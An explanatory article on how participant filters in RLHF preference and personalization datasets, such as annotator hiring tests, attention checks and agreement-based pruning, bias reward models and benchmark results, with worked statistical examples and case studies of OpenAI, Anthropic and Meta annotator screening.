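# How participant filtering in preference and personalization datasets biases alignment results

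## Where people are selected when preference data are collected

Developers of AI chatbots train and test their models partly on human judgments. Paid workers or volunteers read two answers to the same request and say which is better, and developers use many thousands of these choices to adjust how a model responds. These participants are rarely a cross-section of the model's eventual users. Some potential participants never hear of the job, some fail an entrance test, and some leave halfway or have their answers thrown out.

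A participant filter is any rule that decides whose judgments enter a dataset or test, whether developers apply it before, during or after collection. The target population is the group for which a result should hold, such as all users of a deployed model. Selection bias is the difference between the result for the people who remain after filtering and the result for the target population.

Who remains after filtering can matter a good deal. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied annotators (people who judge model outputs for developers) who gave clearly different ratings to the same or equivalent items. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That figure alone doesn't show whether the new verdicts were better.

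### From one choice to a trained model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a public dataset of ratings by people in many countries. Someone asked a chatbot who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older open model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred.

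Almost any attentive person would choose the same answer here, because one answer is right. Other prompts have no single right answer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, so which reply is recorded as preferred depends on who is judging.

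A developer can't ask people about every response a model might write. So the developer trains a reward model, which scores responses as people would. The usual recipe is to take a language model, remove its final layer and add one that outputs a single number. Nobody observes the "true" scores, only the choices, and the standard link between the two is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

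P(a person prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward for response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all preference pairs.

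The formula has no term for the annotator. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting reward gap between A and B is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The 30 who chose B only lower the predicted probability that A is preferred, exactly as 30 careless clicks on B would. The reward model therefore cannot distinguish considered disagreement from noise, which is a large part of why developers want to clean the data first.

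Preference fine-tuning then trains the language model further to produce responses people prefer. In the two-stage version, the model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because unrestricted training on an imperfect reward tends to exploit the reward's errors. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and fits the preference pairs directly. It replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with β·log(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to response y, π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the two models close.

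OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used the two-stage approach. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so adding or losing one busy annotator changes the number of comparisons substantially. They acknowledge that the procedure aligns the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

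### Conditioning on a user's history

An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score whoever is asking. When it is fitted to people who disagree, it averages over their preferences and leans toward the majority, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. A personalized reward model replaces r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x, with r(x, y | z), where z is information about the user. Often z is the user history, which consists of the user's earlier texts, ratings or choices.

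The simplest way to give a model a user's history is to paste it into the prompt. In one prompt, Zhang and colleagues show the model ten earlier prompts, each with the response the user preferred, and ask it to take those choices into account without mentioning them. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) has a version for product reviews, in which the model receives a person's previous reviews and must write a new one in the same style and tone.

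The alternative is to store each user's preferences in the model's parameters. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained a model that learned ten artificial tokens for each person from their ratings and placed them before the prompt. This works only for seen users, whose data were in the training set. Unseen users get a generic set of tokens that reflects what the training users had in common.

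Researchers score personalization in two main ways. When the data are choices, they hold some back and ask the model to predict them. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a prediction as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher than the rejected one, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. When the data are texts, the model writes something and researchers compare it with what the user wrote. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) uses LaMP, a common benchmark that includes both kinds of task. Identifying the right citation for a scholar is scored by accuracy, and generating a news headline is scored by ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts the words that two texts share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

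Overlap is a crude measure because a good reply in different words scores badly. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) cites several studies in which such measures agreed poorly with human judgments of dialogue. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) therefore adds ratings from 1 to 10 by an evaluator that can see the user's history.

The personalization gain is a personalized model's improvement over one that lacks information about the user. If a shared model predicts 62 of 100 held-out choices and a personalized one predicts 67, the gain is five percentage points. Calculating either score requires at least one rating from each person as history and another held out for testing, so a person who left a single rating can't be included in the test.

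### Where people drop out

Commercial developers publish little that would help outsiders count the people missing from their preference data. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found only limited detail on how they select and train annotators or filter the data afterwards. Most of what outsiders know comes from published datasets and academic studies, which lose people before anyone writes a rule for excluding them.

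The recruitment pool is the first filter on who takes part. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) recruited speakers of different languages through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Education levels were skewed differently for each language, and there were too few Chinese participants to balance the samples. Many Prolific workers are also experienced at evaluating AI and have a financial reason to pay attention, so they poorly represent users such as a student using a chatbot before an exam.

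Hiring tests are the next point of selection. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. It measured how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups and how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs. The reward model's training data therefore excluded the preferences of people who did badly on the test.

Developers check annotators' work once it begins. When Zhang and colleagues collected a dataset for Meta, they included attention tests in which only one response was relevant to the prompt. For example, a request for a science essay might come with one essay, a recipe, a joke and text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The team removed annotators who failed two or more of these tests during training. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 people for failing multiple quality or performance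 checks.

Other removals happen after the answers are collected. *SIPO* (2025) discarded responses from annotators who chose the same side in almost every comparison between two generated images. The software had randomized which model's image appeared on each side, so this pattern can hardly reflect the images themselves. Few would object to removing such spam annotators, who answer without doing the task. Rules based on disagreement with other annotators are riskier because they also remove minority annotators, who do the task in good faith but often disagree with the majority.

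Researchers can also lose participants when they build a test or an analysis from existing data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reuses PRISM and keeps only conversations with at least two rated opening responses of three words or more. Of PRISM's 1,500 participants, 1,396 have a qualifying conversation. Researchers who build personalization benchmarks have a stronger motive to select participants, because a method looks better on people with earlier texts it can use. In *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025), scores generally rose as the model saw more of a user's earlier texts, with the largest gains between zero and three texts.

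Finally, studies lose participants when they need the same people again. Kirk and colleagues went back to PRISM's participants two years later and ran their experiment with 530 of the original 1,500. Fewer people are lost over shorter gaps. *Tailored to you* (2026) held one session a day for five days. Of the 1,107 people who finished the first session, 999 finished all five, and the results cover the 992 of those who passed at least one attention check. Drop-out didn't detectably differ between the experimental conditions, which helps the comparison between them, but the people who left might still have reacted differently from those who stayed. Everyone in the study had also confirmed in advance that they could spare 20 to 35 minutes on five consecutive days.

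These losses compound. PRISM recruited through Prolific, so the 530 people who came back had already joined the site, signed up for the first study and finished it.

### Filtering comparisons instead of people

A developer can also keep every annotator and delete individual comparisons. *Omni-Reward* (2025) describes removing 15% of its samples because the annotators reached no consensus on which output was better. This kind of filter disproportionately removes the judgments of annotators who are often in the minority, even though the rule applies to comparisons rather than people.

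Suppose 90 of 100 annotators prefer the secular reply to the grieving user and 10 prefer the religious one. Three randomly chosen annotators judge each pair of this kind, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. A judgment from one of the 90 is kept about 81% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a judgment from one of the 10. The smaller group's share of the judgments therefore falls from 10% to about 0.1%. A reward model fitted to all the data would predict a 90% chance that an annotator prefers the secular reply, but one fitted to the remaining pairs would predict 99.9%. The developer has not removed any annotators, so a count of them would show no loss.

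Some filters act earlier, on the prompts. According to Ma and colleagues, an older benchmark, PersonalRewardBench, keeps only queries that suit personalization. This gives less weight to people who mostly ask routine questions, though no rule mentions them.

Whether deleting disagreement is a mistake depends on the annotators' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that designers seldom make this role explicit. If annotators apply the developer's policy to cases the developer has no time to judge, a dissenting answer is probably an error, and checking agreement makes sense. The same is true for questions of fact. But annotators may also represent what the public prefers, or exercise some authority on the public's behalf. In those roles there is no reason to expect them to agree, and a filter that requires agreement discards views the developer set out to measure.

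So the removal rate alone is a poor measure of how much a filter distorts the result. Dropping 350 people may do no harm, and a whole group's view may be erased even when nobody is dropped. There are three effects to check for. A filter can inflate reported gains, when an improvement among people with long histories is reported as an improvement among everyone. It can hide failure on typical users, for instance when a method makes responses worse for newcomers but is never tested on them. It can also change whose values are learned, by shifting the balance of choices used to train the reward model.

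## How a selection rule changes an average

Most alignment results are averages over people, such as the share who prefer one response to another or the mean personalization gain. A participant filter changes an average when the people it keeps have a different average from the people it removes. The change equals the share of people removed multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages.

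Let Y be the outcome for one person in the target population. In a comparison of responses A and B, Y is 1 if the person prefers A and 0 otherwise. Let S be 1 if the filter keeps the person and 0 if it removes them. The product YS equals Y for everyone kept and 0 for everyone else, so the average among the people kept is

E[Y | S = 1] = E[YS] / P(S = 1)

Here E is an average over the whole population and P(S = 1) is the share of people kept. The covariance of Y and S, which measures how far they rise and fall together, is Cov(Y, S) = E[YS] − E[Y]·P(S = 1). Subtracting E[Y] from both sides of the first formula therefore gives

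E[Y | S = 1] − E[Y] = Cov(Y, S) / P(S = 1)

The left side is the selection bias. The covariance is positive if people with high values of Y are more likely to stay, and negative if they are more likely to be removed. If passing the filter is unrelated to Y, the covariance is zero and the average does not change. For example, randomly removing 90% of participants would make the estimate noisier without biasing it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives this identity and stresses that it needs no assumptions, because the two sides are algebraically equal.

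Equivalently, the bias equals the share of people removed times the difference between the kept and removed groups' averages. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues split annotators at the median inconsistency and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. If the halves count equally, removing the less consistent half raises the average by about 6.6 points.

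### A test that reverses a majority

In an invented example, 450 of 1,000 people prefer response A and 550 prefer response B. A developer gives everyone a qualification test, and 60% of those who prefer A pass, compared with 40% of those who prefer B. That leaves 270 people who prefer A and 220 who prefer B, so A leads with 55.1% of those who remain, although most of the original population prefers B.

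The identity gives the same answer. E[YS] is 0.27, and E[Y]·P(S = 1) is 0.45 × 0.49 = 0.2205, so the covariance is 0.0495. Dividing by 0.49 gives 0.101, which is the increase from 45% to 55.1%. This increase can occur without anyone intending it. For example, the test might measure grammar, and the people who like A might have had more schooling in the language of the test.

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to all 1,000 people would estimate the reward difference r(A) − r(B) as ln(450/550), or about −0.20. Fitted to the 490 who passed, it gives ln(270/220), or about +0.20. The filter adds ln(60/40), or about 0.41, to the difference. Only the ratio of the pass rates matters, so a much harsher test with pass rates of 6% and 4% would add the same amount. A lenient test can also reverse the result. If 96% of the people who prefer A and 76% of those who prefer B pass, the developer keeps 850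 of the 1,000 people, and A wins by 432 to 418.

Preference fine-tuning then pushes the model the wrong way. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible trained model satisfies

π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

where π₀ is again the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives A and B with equal probability, and β is 0.1. When it produces one of the two, a model trained on everyone's choices would pick A about 12% of the time. Trained on the filtered choices, it would pick A about 89% of the time. The population was almost evenly split, but a weak penalty turns a small reward difference into a strong habit.

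### A benchmark that admits only heavy users

The same arithmetic applies to personalization gains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benchmark includes only people with at least 50 earlier ratings. These people are 20% of the population and gain 6 points of accuracy from personalization, while the other 80% gain 1 point. The average gain across the population is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 points, but the benchmark's average is 6.

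Now suppose the method overfits to two or three ratings and lowers each light user's score by 1 point. The average gain falls to 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4 points, and four users in five are worse off. If light users lost more than 1.5 points each, the average would be a loss. The benchmark would still show a gain of 6 points however much light users lost, because it excludes their results.

### Why more data from the same pool doesn't help

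A larger dataset would not fix the problem. If the developer with the qualification test recruits a million people instead of a thousand, with the same preferences and pass rates, 490,000 remain and 55.1% of them prefer A. The usual 95% margin of error shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 0.14, but the estimate is still 10 points too high.

Meng rewrites the bias as a product of three terms:

bias = ρ · √((1 − f) / f) · σ

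Here ρ is the correlation between Y and S, f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. In the qualification example, the three factors in the formula are about 0.20, 1.02 and 0.50. The number of people in the data matters only through f, so a million judgments from a population of hundreds of millions is still a small amount of data for this purpose.

One way to measure the damage is the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. It is roughly f / ((1 − f)ρ²), which comes to 24 in the qualification example. The 490,000 people who passed the test tell the developer about as much about the population's preference as 24 people picked at random would. Survey software usually prints a different effective sample size. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this usual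 version accounts for the extra variance from weighting but ignores any remaining selection bias.

Even small differences in selection can bias an average. *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) considers testing 0.3% of a population in which 5% are infected. If infected people are 5% more likely than others to be tested, the effective sample size is about 8,500. If they are 25% more likely, it falls to 345.

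Real surveys show losses on this scale. Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between intending to vote for Donald Trump in 2016 and saying so in a large election survey. With a correlation that small, an estimate based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, is only as accurate as one from a random sample of about 400. For a poll on the 2024 election, *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds that the effective sample size fell by more than 99% in the biggest states.

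*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examines a survey of Facebook users that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, the survey overestimated the share of vaccinated US adults by 17 percentage points, and its effective sample size in April was below 10. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, tracked the official figures well. Preference datasets are far smaller than the Facebook survey, so ordinary sampling error matters more for them. Collecting more judgments reduces that error but not the bias from how participants were selected.

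Bradley and colleagues could measure the bias because the government counted vaccinations independently. Meng points out that the correlation can't be estimated directly from the sample, since everyone in it has S = 1. There is no official count of what chatbot users prefer, so a developer who wants to know what a filter did needs judgments from some of the people it removed, or assumptions about them. Weighting and bounds, discussed near the end, are two ways to use such judgments or assumptions.

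Asking the same annotators for more judgments also has limited benefit. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on how far a reward model's error on its training data can differ from its error in the population. As the number of judgments per annotator increases, the bound levels off at a value that depends on how much the average error varies between people. Only adding annotators can lower it further. For a fixed total number of judgments, the bound is tightest when each judgment comes from a newly drawn person. But the proof assumes that these people are drawn from the target population, so recruiting more annotators who have passed the same test only improves the estimate of what people who pass that test prefer.

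### A filtered target or a biased estimate

The 55.1% figure correctly describes the people who passed the test, but it is a biased estimate when a developer uses it for all 1,000. A developer therefore can't say whether a filter causes bias before choosing what to estimate. The target could be an average over everyone, an average within a subgroup, or a separate estimate for each person. Liu and colleagues regard this choice as the central statistical challenge when annotators differ.

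Sometimes the filtered group is the right target. If a company sells a writing assistant only to people who upload years of drafts, the gain measured on heavy users is the relevant one. The result also depends on whether the average is taken over people or messages. Suppose each heavy user in the benchmark example sends ten times as many messages as a light user. Heavy users then send five-sevenths of all messages, and where light users gain 1 point, the average gain is about 4.6 points per message, compared with 2 per person. A developer may need either figure, depending on what they want to measure.

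When a task needs expertise, such as checking drug doses, the developer wants the judgment of people who know the correct dose, and the public's average opinion is irrelevant. The target population is then qualified clinicians, and the filter has to be judged against that population. If the hiring process also requires an essay in English, it may remove competent nurses who write English as a second language. If those nurses would judge answers differently from the clinicians who remain, the estimate of expert opinion is biased, even though excluding laypeople was justified.

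A biased dataset can also be good enough for a comparison. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) made this argument in *Big data, big problems*, defending the Facebook survey they helped run. They accepted that it overestimated vaccination but had designed it to detect trends and compare places. In their simulations for one date in March 2021, a random sample needed nearly 4,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did. An earlier draft by Bradley and colleagues had put the survey's effective sample size at 20 for a different task, estimating the national rate.

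This defense works when the bias is similar on both sides of the comparison. That was only partly true of the survey, whose error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated the rise in vaccination as well as the level. Personalization benchmarks have the same problem. The method that gains 6 points for heavy users and loses 1 for light users outscores a more cautious method that gains 3 for heavy users and 2 for light users, because the benchmark includes only heavy users. Across the population, the cautious method has the higher average gain, 2.2 points against 0.4.

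### Losing the variation that personalization needs

A filter can leave an average unchanged and still remove the differences between users that a personalized model has to learn. Suppose a third of users want short answers, a third want medium ones and a third want long ones. A rule that removes people with unusual tastes might drop everyone who wants short or long answers. The average preferred length stays the same, so the identity gives a bias of zero, but the model's training data no longer includes anyone who wants a short or long answer.

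Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, tries to specify how much variety among users is enough. The theory gives each user i a reward of the form

R_i(x, y) = λ_i · φ(x, y)

where φ is a list of features of response y to prompt x, shared by all users, and λ_i is the list of weights that user i puts on them. The model must learn both from people's choices. Kang's condition is that the users' weights, taken together, must cover every direction in the features that could change which response is best for someone. A simple way to guarantee this is for the matrix G = E[λ_i λ_iᵀ] to have full rank, which means that any change to the features would alter at least one user's rewards.

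For instance, let the two features be warmth and religious content, and let three users have weights (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (2, 0). They disagree about warmth, but none of them cares about religious content, so G lacks full rank and we can learn nothing about that feature from their choices. Adding a thousand users who care only about warmth would not fix this, even if they varied in age and nationality, but adding one user with weights (1, 1) would.

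Kang measures success by regret, the reward users lose when the model's top-ranked response isn't their best one. If the condition holds, a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favoring the responses it currently scores highest has total regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to bring expected regret down to ε grows only with log(1/ε). If the condition fails, then by Kang's theorem regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner that stays within a fixed factor of the starting model's probabilities. Kang therefore claims that user diversity is both necessary and sufficient for bounded regret.

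The theorem assumes a finite set of users, rewards that are weighted sums of shared features, and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula or its extension to several options. The possible reward models must form a closed and bounded set, and each user's best response must beat every alternative by at least a fixed margin.

These assumptions seem to undermine the claim that the condition is necessary. If the condition failed, the set would contain pairs of models that gave these users almost identical rewards but recommended different responses. Because the set is closed and bounded, some pair would then give identical rewards but disagree about the best response, which is impossible when the best response is unique. So under these assumptions the condition apparently can't fail, and the lower bound never applies. Kang's simulations don't settle whether the condition is necessary, because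 the online runs all use the same ten simulated users, who were chosen to satisfy it.

For participant filters, the more important assumption is that the people who supply the data and the people the model serves come from the same distribution. The three users who care only about warmth can all get excellent responses from a model that has learned nothing about religious content. The harm falls on the person the filter removed, whose regret the theorem does not include.

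Barreto and colleagues come closer to testing how losing variation affects a model. They simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 features of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. One reward model learned shared features from choices labeled by annotator. Given ten choices from a new user, it predicted that user's other preferences correctly about 70% of the time. A second model learned its features from the pooled choices without annotator labels, then adjusted its final layer to the same ten choices. It did no better than a model with no personalization. This suggests that a short user history can't make up for features the model failed to learn in training. But the new users came from the same distribution as the annotators, so predictions might be less accurate for people excluded by a filter.

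Another experiment in the same work replaced users with existing reward models, eight for one dataset and ten for another. These models agreed so often that the team dropped every comparison in which two or fewer of them dissented from the majority. Here S selects comparisons instead of people, and it favors those where personalization can help most. The personalized model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but its average advantage would probably have been smaller if every comparison had been kept.

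## Hiring tests for agreement, writing skill and language

The qualification test in the last section and its pass rates were invented. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their hiring for three real projects from 2022 and 2023 in enough detail to show what applicants had to do. The projects are several model generations old, but companies have published little about hiring annotators since.

### Agreeing with OpenAI's researchers

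OpenAI found candidates for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data workers. Some of the prompts were sensitive, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted annotators who would notice when a prompt or an answer might upset someone. They judged candidates on four criteria:

1. Candidates flagged sensitive material in a set of prompts and answers. This meant anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political content. The researchers had flagged the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
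2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that needed a nuanced reply, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

For the last criterion, OpenAI relied on what candidates said about themselves, because it wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content about many groups but couldn't legally hire people by demographic criteria. The final choice was partly subjective. The researchers looked for 75% agreement on both flags and rankings and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but they treated these as soft cutoffs.

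A 75% cutoff may be hard to meet because people often disagree about which answer is better. The contractors OpenAI hired agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and researchers in an earlier project on summaries agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If the rankings in the hiring test were as hard as those, a typical researcher could have missed the cutoff.

OpenAI hired about 40 people, and 19 of them answered an anonymous survey. About 90% of the respondents had a degree, roughly three-quarters were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each (about four people), followed by American at 17%. Nobody surveyed the rejected candidates, so these figures can't separate the effect of the test from that of recruiting on those two platforms.

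### What unscreened annotators can show

OpenAI also hired a second set of annotators from the same vendors, who never took the screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it was built from, at about the same rate as the screened team.

The unscreened group presumably included some people who would have passed the test and some who would have failed. It is therefore suitable for estimating selection bias, but it shows less about the people the test would reject. Suppose the screened group chose a model 2 percentage points more often than the unscreened group. The difference between people who would pass and people who would fail is then 10 points if the test rejects one candidate in five, but only 2.5 points if it rejects four in five. Ouyang and colleagues don't report the rejection rate.

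The models also differed too much in quality for this to be a sensitive check. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and GPT-3 was more likely to fail to follow the instruction at all. Almost anyone who wants a request answered would choose the same way. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, so disagreement over a few political or religious answers would barely change the average. The result is good evidence that InstructGPT's advantage didn't depend on the tastes of 40 people, but weak evidence that screening left judgments on contested questions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

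They also split their annotators into five groups, trained the reward model on four and used it to predict the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the group left out, compared with 72.4% for people in the training data. All five groups apparently came from the screened team, so this measures how well the model predicts the choices of new people who passed the same test.

The unscreened annotators also agreed with each other more often than the screened ones (77.3% vs. 72.6%). The two groups may have judged different answers, so this doesn't prove that screening lowered agreement. But there is no evidence here that choosing annotators who agreed with the researchers made them agree more with each other.

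### Choosing good writers at Anthropic

In the same year, Anthropic largely let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and didn't select them for agreement (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. Annotators wrote their own prompts, so the researchers could check their writing by reading some of the conversations.

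Anthropic began hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a site for small paid tasks. It invited US-based workers with MTurk's "Masters" qualification, which is given to people with a strong record on the site. Anthropic had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and thought their data was considerably worse, but it based this impression on spot-checks rather than a systematic study.

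About 20 of the invited workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and made a list of people to keep working with. They didn't evaluate workers who had contributed less, so in effect only prolific workers could be selected.

Anthropic vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similar way. It ended up with around 30 "select" workers, about half from each site. A second group of MTurk Masters worked less regularly and mostly did "red-team" tasks, in which they tried to provoke harmful answers.

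Anthropic paid MTurk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour. The select workers from MTurk did more work and had quicker conversations, and they usually supplied 80–85% of the select group's comparisons each week. The average MTurk worker in the group therefore contributed roughly four to six times as many comparisons as the average Upwork worker. An ordinary reward model gives each comparison equal weight, so the way Anthropic paid people helped determine whose preferences counted most.

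When the researchers later made their own choices on about 320 examples, they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time. A test like OpenAI's might have rejected many of these annotators. However, when Bai and colleagues had annotators review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. As conversations became more sophisticated, it was harder to say which answer was better. Using a strict agreement cutoff to measure quality would remove some of the people who tackle hard questions, or lead them to stick to easy ones.

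### Llama 2's four tests

Meta combined both kinds of screening for Llama 2, a family of models it released in July 2023. Candidates took four tests:

| Test | What candidates did | What they needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Three timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, 50 minutes in all | 90% on the first section to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
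| Sensitive topics | 42 questions, including ranking answers and writing two of their own | Agreement with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| Quality judgments | 31 questions that involved grading and ranking answers | Agreement with Meta's team on more than 26 questions |
| Writing answers | Replies to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

More than 26 out of 31 means at least 27, or 87%, well above OpenAI's soft cutoff. Meta took the reference answers from members of its team and described the test as measuring agreement with the team's preferences.

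Chalkidis questions whether these tests applied to people who supplied preference pairs or only to those who wrote example answers for an earlier stage of training. Meta presented the tests as a way to choose annotators for several data collection tasks, two of which involved ranking answers, so the tests probably covered both groups. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but didn't publish the number of annotators or any demographic information about them.

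### When agreement measures opinion

If a test asks who the South African president is, a candidate who disagrees with the researchers has probably made a mistake. The answers to many other questions depend on what the candidate thinks matters most. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One reply reassures the user and recommends sleep, another lists possible causes including depression and a brain tumor, and a third says to see a doctor. An annotator who values reducing anxiety, being accurate and referring people to experts still has to decide which comes first, so a careful candidate can rank the replies differently from the developer.

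A test that mixes both types of question can turn a modest difference in outlook into a large difference in pass rates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 21 of Meta's 31 questions had a right answer and the other 10 were matters of taste or priority. Two equally careful candidates each get the questions with a right answer correct 95% of the time. On the remaining 10, the first candidate agrees with the team 90% of the time and the second agrees half the time. The first has about a 95% chance of scoring at least 27, and the second has about a 20% chance.

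If applicants were split evenly between these two outlooks, about 82% of those who passed would share the team's outlook. On a question where the two groups always chose opposite answers, the test would add ln(0.950/0.205), or about 1.5, to the fitted reward difference. The pass rates of 60% and 40% in the earlier example added only 0.41.

A developer can reduce this effect by scoring the two types of question separately. Candidates would have to answer the factual questions correctly, and the developer could use their other answers to see the range of opinion in the pool. None of the three projects describes doing this.

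### Schooling, language and expertise

A timed grammar test also favors people who studied in English or grew up speaking it. The size of this advantage is unknown for these projects, because none of them published pass rates by schooling, first language or country.

Anthropic's demographic surveys come closest to measuring the effect of the writing checks. Among 115 general workers, 35% had no college degree, compared with 18% of 28 select workers. This is consistent with the writing checks favoring educated people, but the gap could be chance, since 18% of 28 is only five people. The age difference is clearer, with 39% of general workers aged 45 or over, compared with 11% of select workers. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the writing checks, because about half the select workers came from Upwork, whose freelancers may have been younger and more educated to begin with. The general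 workers also weren't a cross-section of the public, since they all lived in the US and held the Masters qualification.

Writing skill matters when annotators write example answers for a model to imitate. It matters less when they only choose between two answers, since someone who makes grammatical mistakes may still know which reply to a grieving person is kinder.

Bai and colleagues guessed that good writers make better judges, but the one relevant check they report doesn't support this. They found that people's performance as reviewers matched poorly with the quality of their own conversations. However, they thought their measures of reviewing quality were noisy, so the guess might still be right.

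Subject knowledge is different from writing skill. Bai and colleagues didn't expect annotators to do much fact-checking, and found that annotators often preferred answers with broken web links. A reward model trained on these annotators' choices did well overall on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it was confidently wrong in three cases, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above one that admitted ignorance. One misleading answer put the minimum number of electoral votes needed to win the US presidency at 250, when it is 270. The researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had been trained only on text from AI models, so the unfamiliar style may have contributed to the mistake.

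A grammar test wouldn't catch this kind of error. OpenAI generally told annotators to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise, although some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they didn't speak. A skip rule lets a nurse judge medical answers and leave legal ones to someone else, so it keeps expertise that rejecting the nurse at the start would lose. But it relies on annotators recognizing when they lack expertise. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports having experts and ordinary annotators judge the same answers, so their results don't show how much an expert panel would have changed the trained models.

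### What the annotator is hired to do

A developer could accept all of this and still defend the agreement tests. OpenAI didn't claim that its contractors spoke for the public. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and answered annotators' questions about difficult cases. Coyne calls the annotators' role "extension" because they extend the designers' judgment. If that is their role, the complaint that they don't resemble the public doesn't apply.

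Coyne gives two reasons a company might want annotators in this role. The company has a legitimate interest in how its product responds to users, at least on matters such as tone. It also remains clearly responsible for the result, because it can't say that independent annotators made the decision.

Buyl and colleagues' study of two public preference datasets, one of them Anthropic's, offers some further support. They concluded that annotators had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily. Testing annotators for agreement with a policy would narrow that latitude. But Anthropic had asked its annotators to use their own intuitions, so a choice that conflicted with someone else's list of principles wasn't necessarily careless.

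If annotators have a different role, the developer needs different tests:

- Annotators who provide evidence about facts should know the subject.
- Annotators who provide evidence about what a community prefers should either be a representative sample of it or be unusually good at telling what its members think. A representative sample needs no special qualifications.
- Annotators who exercise authority on the public's behalf need to be a random or representative selection. Their claim to decide rests on how they were chosen, so rejecting those who disagree with the developer destroys it.

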